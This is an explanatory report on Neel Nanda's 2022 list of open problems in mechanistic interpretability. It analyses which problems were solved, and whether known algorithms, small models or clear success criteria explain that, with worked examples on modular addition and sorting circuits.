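# Ground truth, model size and success criteria as predictors of which interpretability problems were solved quickly

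## What was the 2022 list, and which three properties are being compared?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers set up a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training process adjusts them until the network's outputs are good. Because engineers don't write the network's rules themselves and nobody can simply read them off the numbers, researchers try to reconstruct them, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program.

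In December 2022 Neel Nanda, a researcher in the field, began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (the 2022 list), a list of questions for newcomers. Some of the questions had public answers within months. Others are still open, and researchers dropped some when their methods changed. The list is a useful record because Nanda wrote it before anyone knew which questions would be solved. Three properties could plausibly explain the different outcomes: a known algorithm to check the answer against, a small network, and a clear test of success.

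### The basic concepts

Most of these networks are transformers, the type used in modern language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It is a stack of layers, each of which adds to the lists of numbers it receives from the layers below. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from one position in the text to another. A neuron is a smaller unit that computes a single number from the information at one position. A network's activations are the numbers inside it while it runs.

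A circuit is the subset of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that carries out a given behaviour. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple example from a study of transformers with only one or two layers. In the two-layer models, pairs of attention heads continue repeated text. One head adds information about the previous token to each token. A head in the next layer uses this information to find what followed the current token last time, and raises the probability of the same continuation. If "Neel Nanda" has already appeared in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "Nanda" after the next "Neel".

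Researchers look for circuits by intervening on activations. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) describe this as replacing a component's value with a counterfactual one while the network runs. They note that methods vary widely, with some researchers substituting zeros and others adding random noise. In activation patching, in the sense relevant to the 2022 list, the replacement comes from a run on another input. For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and a matching sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". A researcher copies one activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Rome", that activation carries information about which city is meant.

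Patching of this kind tests one component at a time, whereas causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation. *Causal Scrubbing*, a post by the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, describes the method as removing every causal relationship that should not matter if the explanation is right. A researcher states which parts of the network matter and what information each one carries, then resamples everything else from other inputs and measures how much of the performance remains. If performance drops sharply, the explanation left out something important. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues thought that researchers had done little work on how well an interpretation explains what it describes.

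A feature is one property of the input, such as "this token is a verb". Ideally each neuron would represent one feature, but neurons often respond to several unrelated ones because the network stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Small artificial networks sometimes fit five features into two dimensions by arranging them like the corners of a pentagon. A sparse autoencoder, a later tool for undoing superposition, is a second network trained to rewrite the activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

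### The list and its public tables

Nanda had worked at the AI company Anthropic before he wrote the list. When he appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), he was doing independent research and producing teaching material, and was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team. He wrote the list mainly for newcomers to the field and said he had concentrated on problems where he thought progress would be easiest, so it was not a neutral sample of the field's open problems.

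The list was published as an introduction and nine posts, one for each category of problem, which also included motivation, practical tips and resources. Jay Bailey, a reader of the series, then collected the problems in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, and another reader, Kunvar, made a filterable version, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Despite the "200" in the title, the tables have 339 numbered rows. *Card View for COP*, another display of the same data, gives the number of problems in each category. The split by grade below is a tally of the filterable version.

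| Category | Subject | Rows | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | Transformers of one to four layers trained on ordinary text | 23 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuits in the wild | Behaviours of language models not built for study | 38 | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 |
| Algorithmic problems | Small networks trained on tasks such as sorting or addition | 33 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | Neurons and directions that serve several features | 45 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
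| Training dynamics | How circuits form during training | 38 | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 |
| Techniques, tooling and automation | Finding circuits, and finding where methods fail | 59 | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 |
| Image models | Networks that classify or generate pictures | 18 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Networks trained by reward, for example to play games | 22 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Learned features | What individual neurons in language models respond to | 63 | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
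| All | | 339 | 64 | 169 | 91 | 15 |

The letters are Nanda's difficulty grades. An A problem suits a beginner and might take a few days to two weeks after some preparation. A B problem is a substantial project of at least several weeks, though still approachable for a beginner. A C problem is harder or vaguer, and could easily fill an internship of two to three months. A D problem is an ambitious idea that needs a lot of planning before anyone can start. Nanda called all of these very rough subjective guesses. He gave some problems a range, such as B-C, which the filterable table reduces to one letter, usually the easier one.

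The largest group of A problems is in the learned features category, not among the algorithmic problems, and many of these call for open-ended exploration. Row 9.1, "Explore random neurons!", is easy to start but has no defined endpoint, so the grades are not a forecast of which problems would be solved. Some rows are also not single problems. Six of the 339 are "choose your own adventure" prompts, and others are steps in a chain, such as running a tool from an earlier row on a new set of texts. The percentage of the list counted as "solved" depends heavily on how one treats such rows.

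Both tables have one column for finished posts, papers and other documents, and another for people who have started or would like to start. Contributors left comments, which the maintainer approved, so the record is voluntary and somewhat patchy. The two versions do not always agree. For row 3.6, on permuting lists, the spreadsheet links to a document, but the filterable table has nothing. An entry also does not mean that the problem was solved. Under row 3.4, on modular subtraction, the contributor claims only a partial solution.

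The list also became outdated. In July 2024 Nanda added a note saying that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on, noting for example that it did not discuss sparse autoencoders at all. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that published its own list of projects in 2024, said that Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field, but that many of its ideas no longer matched what some researchers considered the frontier. A row without an answer may therefore be a hard problem or just one that people stopped caring about.

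### Ground truth

The first property is ground truth, something known for certain that a finding can be checked against. The term covers two kinds of knowledge that are easy to confuse.

A task has ground truth if we know for certain what its correct outputs are and know at least one algorithm that produces them. Row 3.5, taking the minimum or maximum of two integers, has task ground truth because anyone can list the right answers and write the program. Row 2.36 ("What's up with few-shot learning? How does it work?") lacks it. In few-shot learning, a language model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and nobody had a procedure to compare an explanation with.

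Mechanism ground truth is certain knowledge of how a particular network computes its outputs, for instance because somebody built the computation in. Row 7.4 comes close to this. In it, Nanda asks how well one can hand-write curve detectors, the neurons in an image model that respond to curved lines. Whoever sets the weights of these neurons by hand knows what they compute. Row 3.5 has the first kind of ground truth but not this one. A network trained to find the larger of two numbers could compare them or memorise a table of pairs, and its correct outputs would look the same either way. Nanda had met this problem himself when he found unexpected Fourier transforms in a network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock).

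Task ground truth is the kind that matters for sorting the rows of the list, because nearly all the networks in the list are trained, and trained networks do not come with the other kind.

### Size

Nanda used "tiny" loosely, and applied it even to GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. A stricter definition is more useful for comparison, so here a network is small if it has at most four layers and fewer than 100 million parameters. Four layers is the depth of the largest toy language models that Nanda released to go with the list. The parameter limit is a round number chosen to exclude networks that are shallow but extremely wide. The layer limit is more important. Nanda's rule of thumb was that having few layers matters more than having narrow ones, presumably because each extra layer gives later parts of the network more ways to build on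 earlier ones.

Row 1.1, on fully reverse engineering one neuron in a one-layer language model, concerns a small network. Row 4.43 concerns T5 XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and includes the warning "Expect major infrastructure pain." Some cases in between are harder to classify. Othello-GPT, a network trained to output legal moves in the board game Othello, has rules as exact as those of any sorting task, but its original version has eight layers, which puts it over the cutoff for a small network. Some rows, like the one on exploring the "lottery ticket hypothesis" (roughly, the idea that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task alone), don't specify a network.

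### A clear success criterion

A success criterion is a test, fixed before the work starts, of whether an explanation is good enough. The criterion is clear if two strangers, given the problem and a proposed answer, would use it to reach the same verdict.

This is close to a definition from the forum discussion *In your preferred area of AI alignment, what is the simplest concrete unsolved problem?*, where agg asked for problems for which a neutral third party could consistently tell whether a proposed solution worked. One commenter suggested Nanda's 2022 list. Another thought Nanda meant something different by "concrete", and cited row 1.6, where the task is to search Neuroscope (a website showing the texts that most activate each neuron) for "interesting neurons to focus on". The second commenter seems right, because two people might never agree on whether a neuron is interesting.

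Row 7.4 does much better, since it includes the question of how much performance the hand-written curve detectors recover. Two strangers could put the new neurons into the network, run it on the same images and get the same number. But they would have to agree beforehand on how much recovery is enough, because Nanda gave no figure. None of the rows that call for an explanation has a numerical pass mark. This was partly due to the state of the field. Nanda wrote in his *200 COP in MI* post on techniques that mechanistic interpretability was too young to have an established toolkit or an agreed standard of evidence.

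A small model does not make up for a missing success criterion. One reader loaded a one-layer model from the list and told Nanda he felt a bit lost. An earlier tutorial had given him a specific benchmark, but now he had no particular capability in mind and did not know how to measure performance. Nanda advised him to look for a task that the model does fairly consistently, ideally one he could write code to solve, which in effect meant finding some task ground truth first.

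### Nanda's view of the algorithmic problems

The list's third category, algorithmic tasks, combines known ground truth with small model size. Nanda called this work "interpretability on easy mode". The network usually learns a single task, the researcher knows the exact ground truth about the data and the optimal solution, and the models are tiny. He expected these problems to be easier than the rest, but also less useful.

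He still saw uses for algorithmic problems. Beginners could practise on them, and researchers could try out methods like causal scrubbing where the right answer was already understood. He was most excited about building the simplest model that shows some puzzling behaviour of neural networks, reverse engineering it, and checking whether the lessons hold in larger models. Overall, though, he was "less excited" about algorithmic problems than about some of the other categories. A high success rate among them would not prove him wrong, because he had doubted their value, not their tractability.

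The overlap makes the comparison harder. If problems about small networks with known algorithms were solved first, we can't tell from the category alone whether the size or the algorithm was responsible. The useful rows are those with one property but not the other. Row 1.1 has a small network and no known algorithm. Row 2.37 is about how larger language models add two-digit numbers, a task with an algorithm taught in school. Row 3.8 is about five-digit addition in a network trained only on that task.

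## Which problems closed, and how do they sort by the three properties?

By September 2025, volunteers had entered completed work in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* for 10 of the 33 algorithmic problems, 6 of the 38 problems about circuits in real language models, and none of the 23 problems about toy language models. Toy language models and algorithmic models are both small, but usually only the algorithmic models have a task that someone could also write a program for. If a small network were enough to get a problem solved, the problems about toy language models should have been completed about as often as the algorithmic ones.

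### Counting the rows

Some rows contain only a sign-up, which is easy to mistake for a result. Row 1.9, on how models with three or four layers of attention heads differ from two-layer ones, has a name, an email address and a date in May 2025, but no findings. The table below separates such rows from those with completed work. It also gives a stricter count that leaves out entries with an obvious gap, and the count from *Card View for COP*, the card version of the same list.

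| Category | Rows | Sign-up only | Completed work | Strict count | Card version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The strict count drops six entries. Row 3.4, on modular subtraction, has only the partial solution mentioned earlier. Row 3.11, on whether a network trained on several algorithmic tasks learns the same circuits as networks trained on one each, links to a paper that "may tackle" the question. Row 3.31, on the circuits Othello-GPT uses to track the board and pick a move, links to a post that the contributor labelled "Conceptually". For row 2.2, on continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", contributors described their findings as related or preliminary work. The entry for row 2.12, on choosing the right pronoun, has a web address that also describes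 the circuit as preliminary.

The sixth is row 2.37, the question of how larger language models add two-digit numbers. Its links lead to useful explanations of transformers trained only to add or subtract, but those are a different kind of network.

Nine of the ten algorithmic entries are in the 17 rows that Nanda grouped as "beginner" and "harder" problems, on tasks like sorting lists, finding a maximum and adding five-digit numbers. The other 16 algorithmic rows include vaguer questions, such as how memorisation works or when a common technique misleads, and have only one entry, the conceptual one for Othello-GPT. So even within the category, most completed work is on problems where the task is plain and the right answers are known. One exception is row 3.23, which is about whether modular addition works differently in a network with another type of neuron. It has as much task ground truth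 as anything in the beginner group, but nobody has entered an answer.

The pattern is less clear in the circuits category, where a known rule doesn't separate the solved problems from the unsolved ones. Five of the six entries with completed work concern behaviours with a rule that is easy to state. Two of them, rows 2.18 and 2.19, extend research on indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. But many rows without completed work also have simple rules, including those on forming three-letter acronyms, closing brackets and closing HTML tags.

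Model size is a worse predictor. Most of the networks in the circuits category are far larger than the toy language models, yet the larger networks have six entries and the toy ones have none. If anything, this is the opposite of what we would expect if having a small model mattered most.

The count covers all of these three categories but stops four rows later, at row 4.4. Those four rows add two entries, both on small artificial models of superposition. The count therefore leaves out the remaining 241 problems, including everything on training dynamics, techniques, image models, reinforcement learning and learned features. *Card View for COP* marks four of these later rows as having existing work. Three are about automatically detecting particular types of attention head, and one is about decision transformers, which choose actions instead of words.

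The real number of later entries is higher. *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) was a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. When it closed at the start of 2025, its creator found 28 problems with existing work in the spreadsheet and one more that appeared only in the other version of the list. Eighteen of the spreadsheet's entries are in the first 98 rows, so about ten must come later, and most of those are missing from the card version. If an entry is missing from the card version, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody had done the work. The missing entries don't affect the comparison between toy language models and algorithmic models, because the count covers every row in both groups.

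### How quickly did the entries arrive?

When Manifold opened the question on 20 July 2023, nearly seven months after the list came out, only 12 problems had existing work. By the start of 2025 there were 29. The question resolved at 14% because its creator divided 29 by the 200 in the list's title and rounded down. Dividing by the 339 numbered rows gives a little under 9%. Both figures count any entry, including partial ones, so neither measures the share of problems solved.

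The spreadsheet doesn't record when contributors added their entries, but seven of the 18 entries link to work whose web address includes a date. The earliest is an April 2023 paper on how language models recall facts (row 2.7), a problem with neither a small network nor a textbook algorithm. The explanation of five-digit addition is dated October 2023. Papers from February 2024 appear under the rows on multiple tasks and on automata (simple abstract machines that move between states), and one from May 2024 under the row on graph problems. The algorithmic entries that can be dated therefore took roughly 10 to 17 months.

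This result is weaker than the claim that algorithmic problems were solved fast. The spreadsheet directly shows which problems had completed work by September 2025, but it gives much less evidence about the order in which people solved them. Some of the undated entries are for the easiest tasks, like sorting and taking a maximum, and their contributors may well have finished much earlier.

### Could the gap be chance?

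Suppose that the ten entries had landed at random among the 56 rows on toy language models and algorithmic problems. The first would fall on an algorithmic row with probability 33/56. One algorithmic row would then be used up, so the probability for the second would be 32/55, and so on down to 24/47 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives the chance that every entry misses the toy language models:

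C(33,10) / C(56,10) = 92,561,040 / 35,607,051,480 ≈ 0.0026

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The result is about 1 in 385, but the evidence against chance is weaker than that figure suggests, because the calculation treats the rows as independent draws and they aren't.

A run of blanks may reflect a single decision, because some neighbouring problems are similar. Rows 1.9 to 1.12 all begin with the same question about three- and four-layer models, and rows 1.19 to 1.22 are variations on whether a bigger toy model corrects the mistakes of a smaller one. Someone who wasn't interested in the first problem in either group would probably skip the rest. Entries can also arrive in groups. The same page on addition appears under both 2.37 and 3.8, and someone who has just reverse engineered one small network can reuse the code to try another.

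A few alternative calculations show how much this matters:

| Version of the count | Chance that no entry falls on a toy language model |
|---|---|
| All ten algorithmic entries | 0.0026 |
| Only the seven in the strict count | 0.018 |
| The seven, after merging near-duplicate rows | about 0.03 |
| The four entries in the card version | 0.11 |

In the third line, problems 1.9 to 1.12 count as one row, and so do 1.19 to 1.22. On the algorithmic side, the two rows on in-context regression are also merged into one, as are the three on toy versions of indirect object identification and the two on simplifying the weights of a modular addition network. This leaves 17 toy rows and 29 algorithmic ones. Other people would merge them differently, but it would be hard to get a figure close to 1 in 385 again. The same calculation for the circuits category, with six entries among its 38 rows and the 23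 toy rows, gives 0.05. The evidence that larger models did better than toy ones is therefore weak.

Nobody announced this comparison before the results came in, either. Someone who searches nine categories for a striking difference will usually find one, and the probability above isn't adjusted for that search. The closest thing to a forecast is Manifold's *In 2025, category distribution for solved problems*, a market on how the solved problems would divide between the categories. Its traders gave 27% to circuits in the wild, 17% to algorithmic problems and 14% to toy language models. Very few people traded, so these figures are weak evidence, but they suggest that the toy category's failure wasn't obvious in advance.

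Even a tiny probability would only rule out that researchers picked problems at random, which presumably nobody believed. It wouldn't show that known algorithms caused the gap. Algorithmic problems also differ from toy language model problems in their precedents, their difficulty grades and the kind of person they attract, any of which could have caused it.

### Errors in the public tables

*Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, the post that announced the spreadsheet, says its primary purpose was to help people scan for interesting problems. Its secondary purpose was to avoid duplicated work and help people find collaborators. The spreadsheet was never meant to be a complete record of results, and researchers who publish in the ordinary way have no particular reason to update it.

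As a result, some blank rows have published answers, or at least large parts of answers. Row 3.20, which asks what algorithms or features Othello-GPT has learned, is blank, although *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported that the network represents each square of the board relative to the player whose turn it is. Row 3.13 is also blank. It is about in-context linear regression, where a transformer sees pairs of numbers that follow a hidden linear rule and must predict the next output. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022), published about two weeks before the list came out, argued that transformers trained on such tasks learn something close to a standard fitting procedure.

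Both of these omissions are on the algorithmic side, so correcting them would widen the gap, but correcting any omissions among the toy language models would narrow it. One unrecorded answer there would raise the chance of a result at least this lopsided from 0.0026 to about 0.016, and two would raise it to 0.05. One or two missing answers seem quite possible, since much research on small language models happens in companies and university groups that never used the spreadsheet.

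Other rows have the opposite problem, an entry but no full answer. The clearest cases are the six that the strict count drops. There may be more, because an entry can be very brief. The entry in row 3.9, on predicting the output of a simple program, is just the word "Code".

The spreadsheet also has clerical problems. Row 3.3 is missing its original question, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives as explaining modular addition in a simple network without attention. The row now links to work on finding the maximum of a list, which is closer to row 3.5. The counts above exclude row 3.3. Including it would raise the number of algorithmic entries from 10 to 11, for a problem the linked work doesn't address.

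*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and the card version also drop the final zero from row numbers, so 3.20 appears as a second 3.2 and 3.30 as a second 3.3. This probably explains why the creator of the Manifold count named "6.2" as the one problem listed as solved outside the spreadsheet. Row 6.2, on breaking a technique, has no entry in the card version, but row 6.20, on detecting induction heads (the heads that continue repeated text), does. Anyone who matches the two tables by number alone will attach some answers to the wrong problems.

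The difficulty grades have similarly lost information. Rows 3.31, 3.32 and 3.33 are all graded B-C in the spreadsheet but C, B and C in the filterable version. A comparison of solved problems by grade would depend partly on which table one used.

### Twenty problems, coded by property and outcome

A count by category can't separate the three properties, so the next table codes 20 individual problems from all nine categories. The coding is original to this report.

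In the table, "known algorithm" means task ground truth, and "small" is defined as earlier. None of the 20 rows gives a complete success criterion. "Partly" means the row includes a comparison or measurement but not what result would count as success.

A problem is closed if someone has publicly answered the question as Nanda asked it and nobody has overturned that answer. It is superseded if researchers dropped or replaced the question because their methods or interests changed. It is partly closed if someone has answered part of the question or a closely related one. "Open" is the least certain code because it relies on the absence of an entry, and the errors above show how unreliable that can be.

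| Row | Problem | Known algorithm | Small | Success criterion | Fate | Deciding work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Fully explain one neuron in a one-layer language model | No | Yes | No | Superseded | By July 2024 |
| 1.19 | Does a third layer help to continue repeated words that are split into different tokens? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Open | None |
| 2.2 | Continuing common sequences | Yes | No | No | Partly closed | December 2023 |
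| 2.7 | Recalling facts | No | No | No | Partly closed | April 2023 |
| 2.34 | Translation heads in GPT-J, a larger language model | No | No | No | Open | None |
| 2.37 | Two-digit addition in larger language models | Yes | No | No | Partly closed | October 2023 |
| 3.1 | Sorting fixed-length lists | Yes | Yes | No | Closed | Undated |
| 3.7 | Fibonacci-style sequences | Yes | Yes | No | Open | None |
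| 3.8 | Five-digit addition or subtraction | Yes | Yes | No | Closed | October 2023 |
| 3.11 | One network trained on several algorithmic tasks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly closed | February 2024 |
| 3.13 | In-context linear regression | Yes | Yes | No | Partly closed | December 2022 |
| 3.20 | Algorithms or features in Othello-GPT | Yes | No | No | Partly closed | 2023 |
| 3.28 | The lottery ticket hypothesis | No | Not stated | No | Open | None |
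| 4.1 | Does randomly switching off neurons in training make features line up with single neurons? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Closed | Undated |
| 4.43 | Superposition in T5 XXL | No | No | No | Open | None |
| 5.10 | Why do certain induction heads recur across Nanda's toy models? | No | Yes | No | Open | None |
| 6.20 | Detecting induction heads automatically | Yes | Any | Partly | Closed | Undated |
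| 7.4 | Hand-written curve detectors | No | No | Partly | Open | None |
| 8.8 | Circuits in a decision transformer | No | Not stated | No | Partly closed | Undated |
| 9.1 | Exploring random neurons | No | Not stated | No | Superseded | By July 2024 |

Of the 11 problems with a known algorithm, four are closed, five are partly closed and two are open. Of the nine without one, none is closed and two are partly closed. This agrees with the count by category but doesn't independently confirm it. The table deliberately includes awkward cases and problems with a documented outcome, so the proportions don't carry over to the other 319 problems.

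Seven of the problems combine a known algorithm with a small network, and three of those are closed. Another three have a known algorithm but a larger network (continuing sequences, adding two-digit numbers and Othello-GPT), and researchers have made progress on all of them without closing any. Perhaps a known algorithm gets people started and a small network lets them finish, but ten hand-picked problems can't establish that. Researchers made no progress on the two problems with a small network and no known algorithm, 1.1 and 5.10.

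Row 1.19 is an important exception. The correct continuation of a repeated name is certain even when the name is split into different tokens, and a program could find it. The models have two and three layers, and their accuracy could be measured. The problem comes closer to having all three properties than most of the solved problems, but the spreadsheet lists no answer for it. Row 3.7, on Fibonacci-style sequences, is a similar case, and it is graded as a beginner problem. Having these properties evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone will take a problem on.

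This table isn't a fair test of whether a success criterion predicts closure, because no problem in the sample has a full criterion. Two of the five problems with a partial criterion are closed, compared with two of the 15 without one.

Several of the codes are disputable. The four closed problems are coded from contributors' claims, and their explanations may not be correct. The entry for 4.1 records only that the person who wrote it up "thinks the answer is yes". Row 3.8 is coded as closed on the assumption that addition alone is enough, but a reader who takes "addition/subtraction" to mean both would call it partly closed. On a strict reading of 2.37, work on purpose-built arithmetic networks leaves the question about larger language models entirely open.

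The two superseded rows could also be coded as open, since nobody answered them. They are coded as superseded because both concern individual neurons, and researchers had largely moved on to the features that sparse autoencoders find by the time Nanda stopped recommending the list in July 2024. Row 6.20 is a tool more than an explanation, and it has a known algorithm only in the sense that an induction head's behaviour has an exact definition.

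Factual recall (row 2.7) is the hardest problem to code. It is coded as having no known algorithm. A table of facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, would technically be an algorithm that gives the right outputs, but by that standard nearly any question with a fixed answer would have a known algorithm, and the category would stop being useful. A table of facts also gives a researcher very little idea of what to look for inside the network, whereas the school method for addition at least suggests looking for carried digits. If factual recall were coded as having a known algorithm, the only problem without one on which anyone had made recorded progress would be the decision transformer, where the question was simply "What do you find?"

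## Why did problems with a known algorithm close first?

All four closed problems in the coded sample have a known algorithm, which might help researchers find and test explanations. In 47 + 85, for example, the units give 2 and carry 1, and the tens then give 3 and carry 1. Someone studying a network that adds can therefore look for where it stores the carry. They can label every question in advance by whether it involves a carry, and generate a million more of either kind with known answers. If their explanation implies an answer that the network doesn't give, the explanation is wrong.

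Somebody studying row 1.1, the single neuron in a one-layer language model, can collect texts that activate the neuron and guess what those texts have in common, but they have no independent list of the texts that *should* activate it. The main obstacle is that nobody has code that sorts English texts into groups that should behave alike. A few lines of code can do this for five-digit addition, even though it has 10 billion possible questions, so the number of possible inputs matters less.

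The finished work shows how researchers used the known algorithm, and they didn't always use it in the way the example above suggests.

### Modular addition

Rows 3.3, 3.4 and 3.23 extend work on modular addition that Nanda had done before he wrote the list. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters in total. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

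A person would probably add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead converts each number into a rotation around a circle. Rotations suit the problem because a total that exceeds a full turn wraps around automatically.

Let p be the number at which the addition wraps round, and let w_k = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is called a frequency. At frequency k, the number a becomes a rotation by w_k × a. The method has three steps:

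1. The embedding, a table that turns each input into a list of numbers, supplies cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b). On AXRP, Nanda pointed out that this is easier than it sounds, because the network only has to memorise these functions at 113 points.

2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values together and combine the products, which gives the cosine and sine of the total rotation, w_k(a+b). If A stands for w_k a and B for w_k b, the rules are:

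   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

3. The output weights give every possible answer c a score, called a logit, by rotating back by c and adding up the results over a few frequencies:

   logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Here α_k is the positive weight on frequency k. When c equals a+b mod p, the remaining rotation is zero and each cosine reaches its maximum of 1, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

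The calculation is short enough to do by hand for p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4. The answer should be 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. At k = 1 each unit is a turn of 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°:

cos(total) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sin(total) = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, or two turns of 72°. The calculation has arrived at 2 without ever producing a 7. At k = 2 each unit is a turn of 144°, and the same steps apply. With equal weights on the two frequencies, the scores are:

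| Possible answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone picks the right answer, but the runner-up scores fairly close to it. Adding the second frequency widens the gap from 0.69 to 2.5. A single frequency does much worse with p = 113. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990. The wrong answers that score high differ from one frequency to another, so adding a handful of frequencies together leaves only the correct answer with a high score.

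### The evidence for rotation

If the network works this way, it should depend on only a few of the 56 distinct frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found strong signals at six frequencies in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Deleting any one of the five from the network's output clearly raised the loss, a measure of error, while deleting any of the other 51 did no harm. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, presumably because the rest was noise left over from memorisation.

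They also tried the opposite, removing the ten directions along which the output weights read the neurons (one sine and one cosine for each key frequency). The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the roughly 4.73 that uniform guessing among 113 answers would give.

The formulas also make finer predictions. To compute cos(w_k(a+b)), the network has to weight the product of the cosines and the product of the sines equally, with opposite signs. The measured weights were 44.6 and −43.6 at frequency 14, and 60.5 and −65.5 at frequency 52, a looser match. Across the ten directions, the predicted sine or cosine explained 93% to 98% of the variation.

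The fit is less exact for single neurons. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in one frequency explains more than 85% of the neuron's variation. Replacing those 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. That test didn't alter the other 79 neurons, so they could have been doing something different. But a stricter test, which kept only the sines and cosines of a+b in the whole layer's activity, lowered the loss by 77%.

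Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by inspecting the same network they then tested, but they also repeated the analysis on four networks trained from other random starting points. Each of these used three or four key frequencies, usually different ones, and deleting frequencies had the same effects. The rotation method is therefore a good explanation of networks trained this way, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which other training settings produced different mechanisms.

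The explanation also helped the researchers study training. They tested earlier versions of the network with only the five key frequencies, and performance began to improve well before accuracy on unseen questions did. The rotation method had therefore been forming for thousands of passes while the network still appeared to depend on memorised answers.

### What did the known algorithm contribute?

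Nanda found the network's method by studying its weights, not from a known algorithm. He said on AXRP that it took him a week and a half of staring at the weights to work out the method, which relies on Fourier transforms (the mathematics of splitting a pattern into sines and cosines), and another week or two to refine it. He stressed that the method had not been obvious beforehand. The clue was a set of surprising periodic patterns that his co-author Tom Lieberum had noticed inside the network.

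Knowing the task still helped a great deal, mostly with checking. Nanda could run the network on all 12,769 questions and check every answer. The inputs also have a natural order, so he could draw a neuron's activity as a 113 × 113 grid, see stripes in it, and measure how often they repeated. The sentences a language model might read can't all be laid out in a comparable way. Once he suspected rotation, he could use trigonometry to calculate the exact value of every intermediate step. A known algorithm seems to make a hypothesis much easier to test, even when it doesn't suggest the right one.

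Other researchers can then reuse the tests. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied the same check on sine and cosine products to a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. The same trigonometric identities fit that model well.

### Sorting with one attention head

Four problems from the list show how far this applies to other tasks. The times in the table run from the list's publication to the first dated answer, so they include any months when nobody was working on the problem.

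| Row | Network | Claimed method | Main test | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, sorting | One layer, one attention head | Find the nearest larger number | Inspecting attention patterns | Unknown |
| 3.8, five-digit addition | One layer, three attention heads | Add each column and check two columns to the right for carries | Disabling heads and predicting failures | About 10 months |
| 3.11, several tasks | One layer, p = 97 | Sines and cosines, in a different pattern for each operation | Frequency measurements and reuse of trained parts | About 14 months |
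| 3.12, automata | Six layers | Trace a path back from the goal | Probes and interventions on activations | About 14 months |

Sorting is the simplest of the four. Bagiński and Kolly, who describe themselves as beginners, submitted *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* to a hackathon about four hours before the deadline. The entry is undated, but the work probably took days rather than months. According to Bagiński's summary, posted under the username MatthewBaggins, they trained a one-layer, attention-only transformer on lists with no repeated numbers. It attends to numbers in the unsorted list that are larger than the current one, most strongly to the closest. If the list is 4, 6, 2, 9 and the output so far is 2, 4, the model attends to 6 and 9, but more strongly to 6, which it outputs next.

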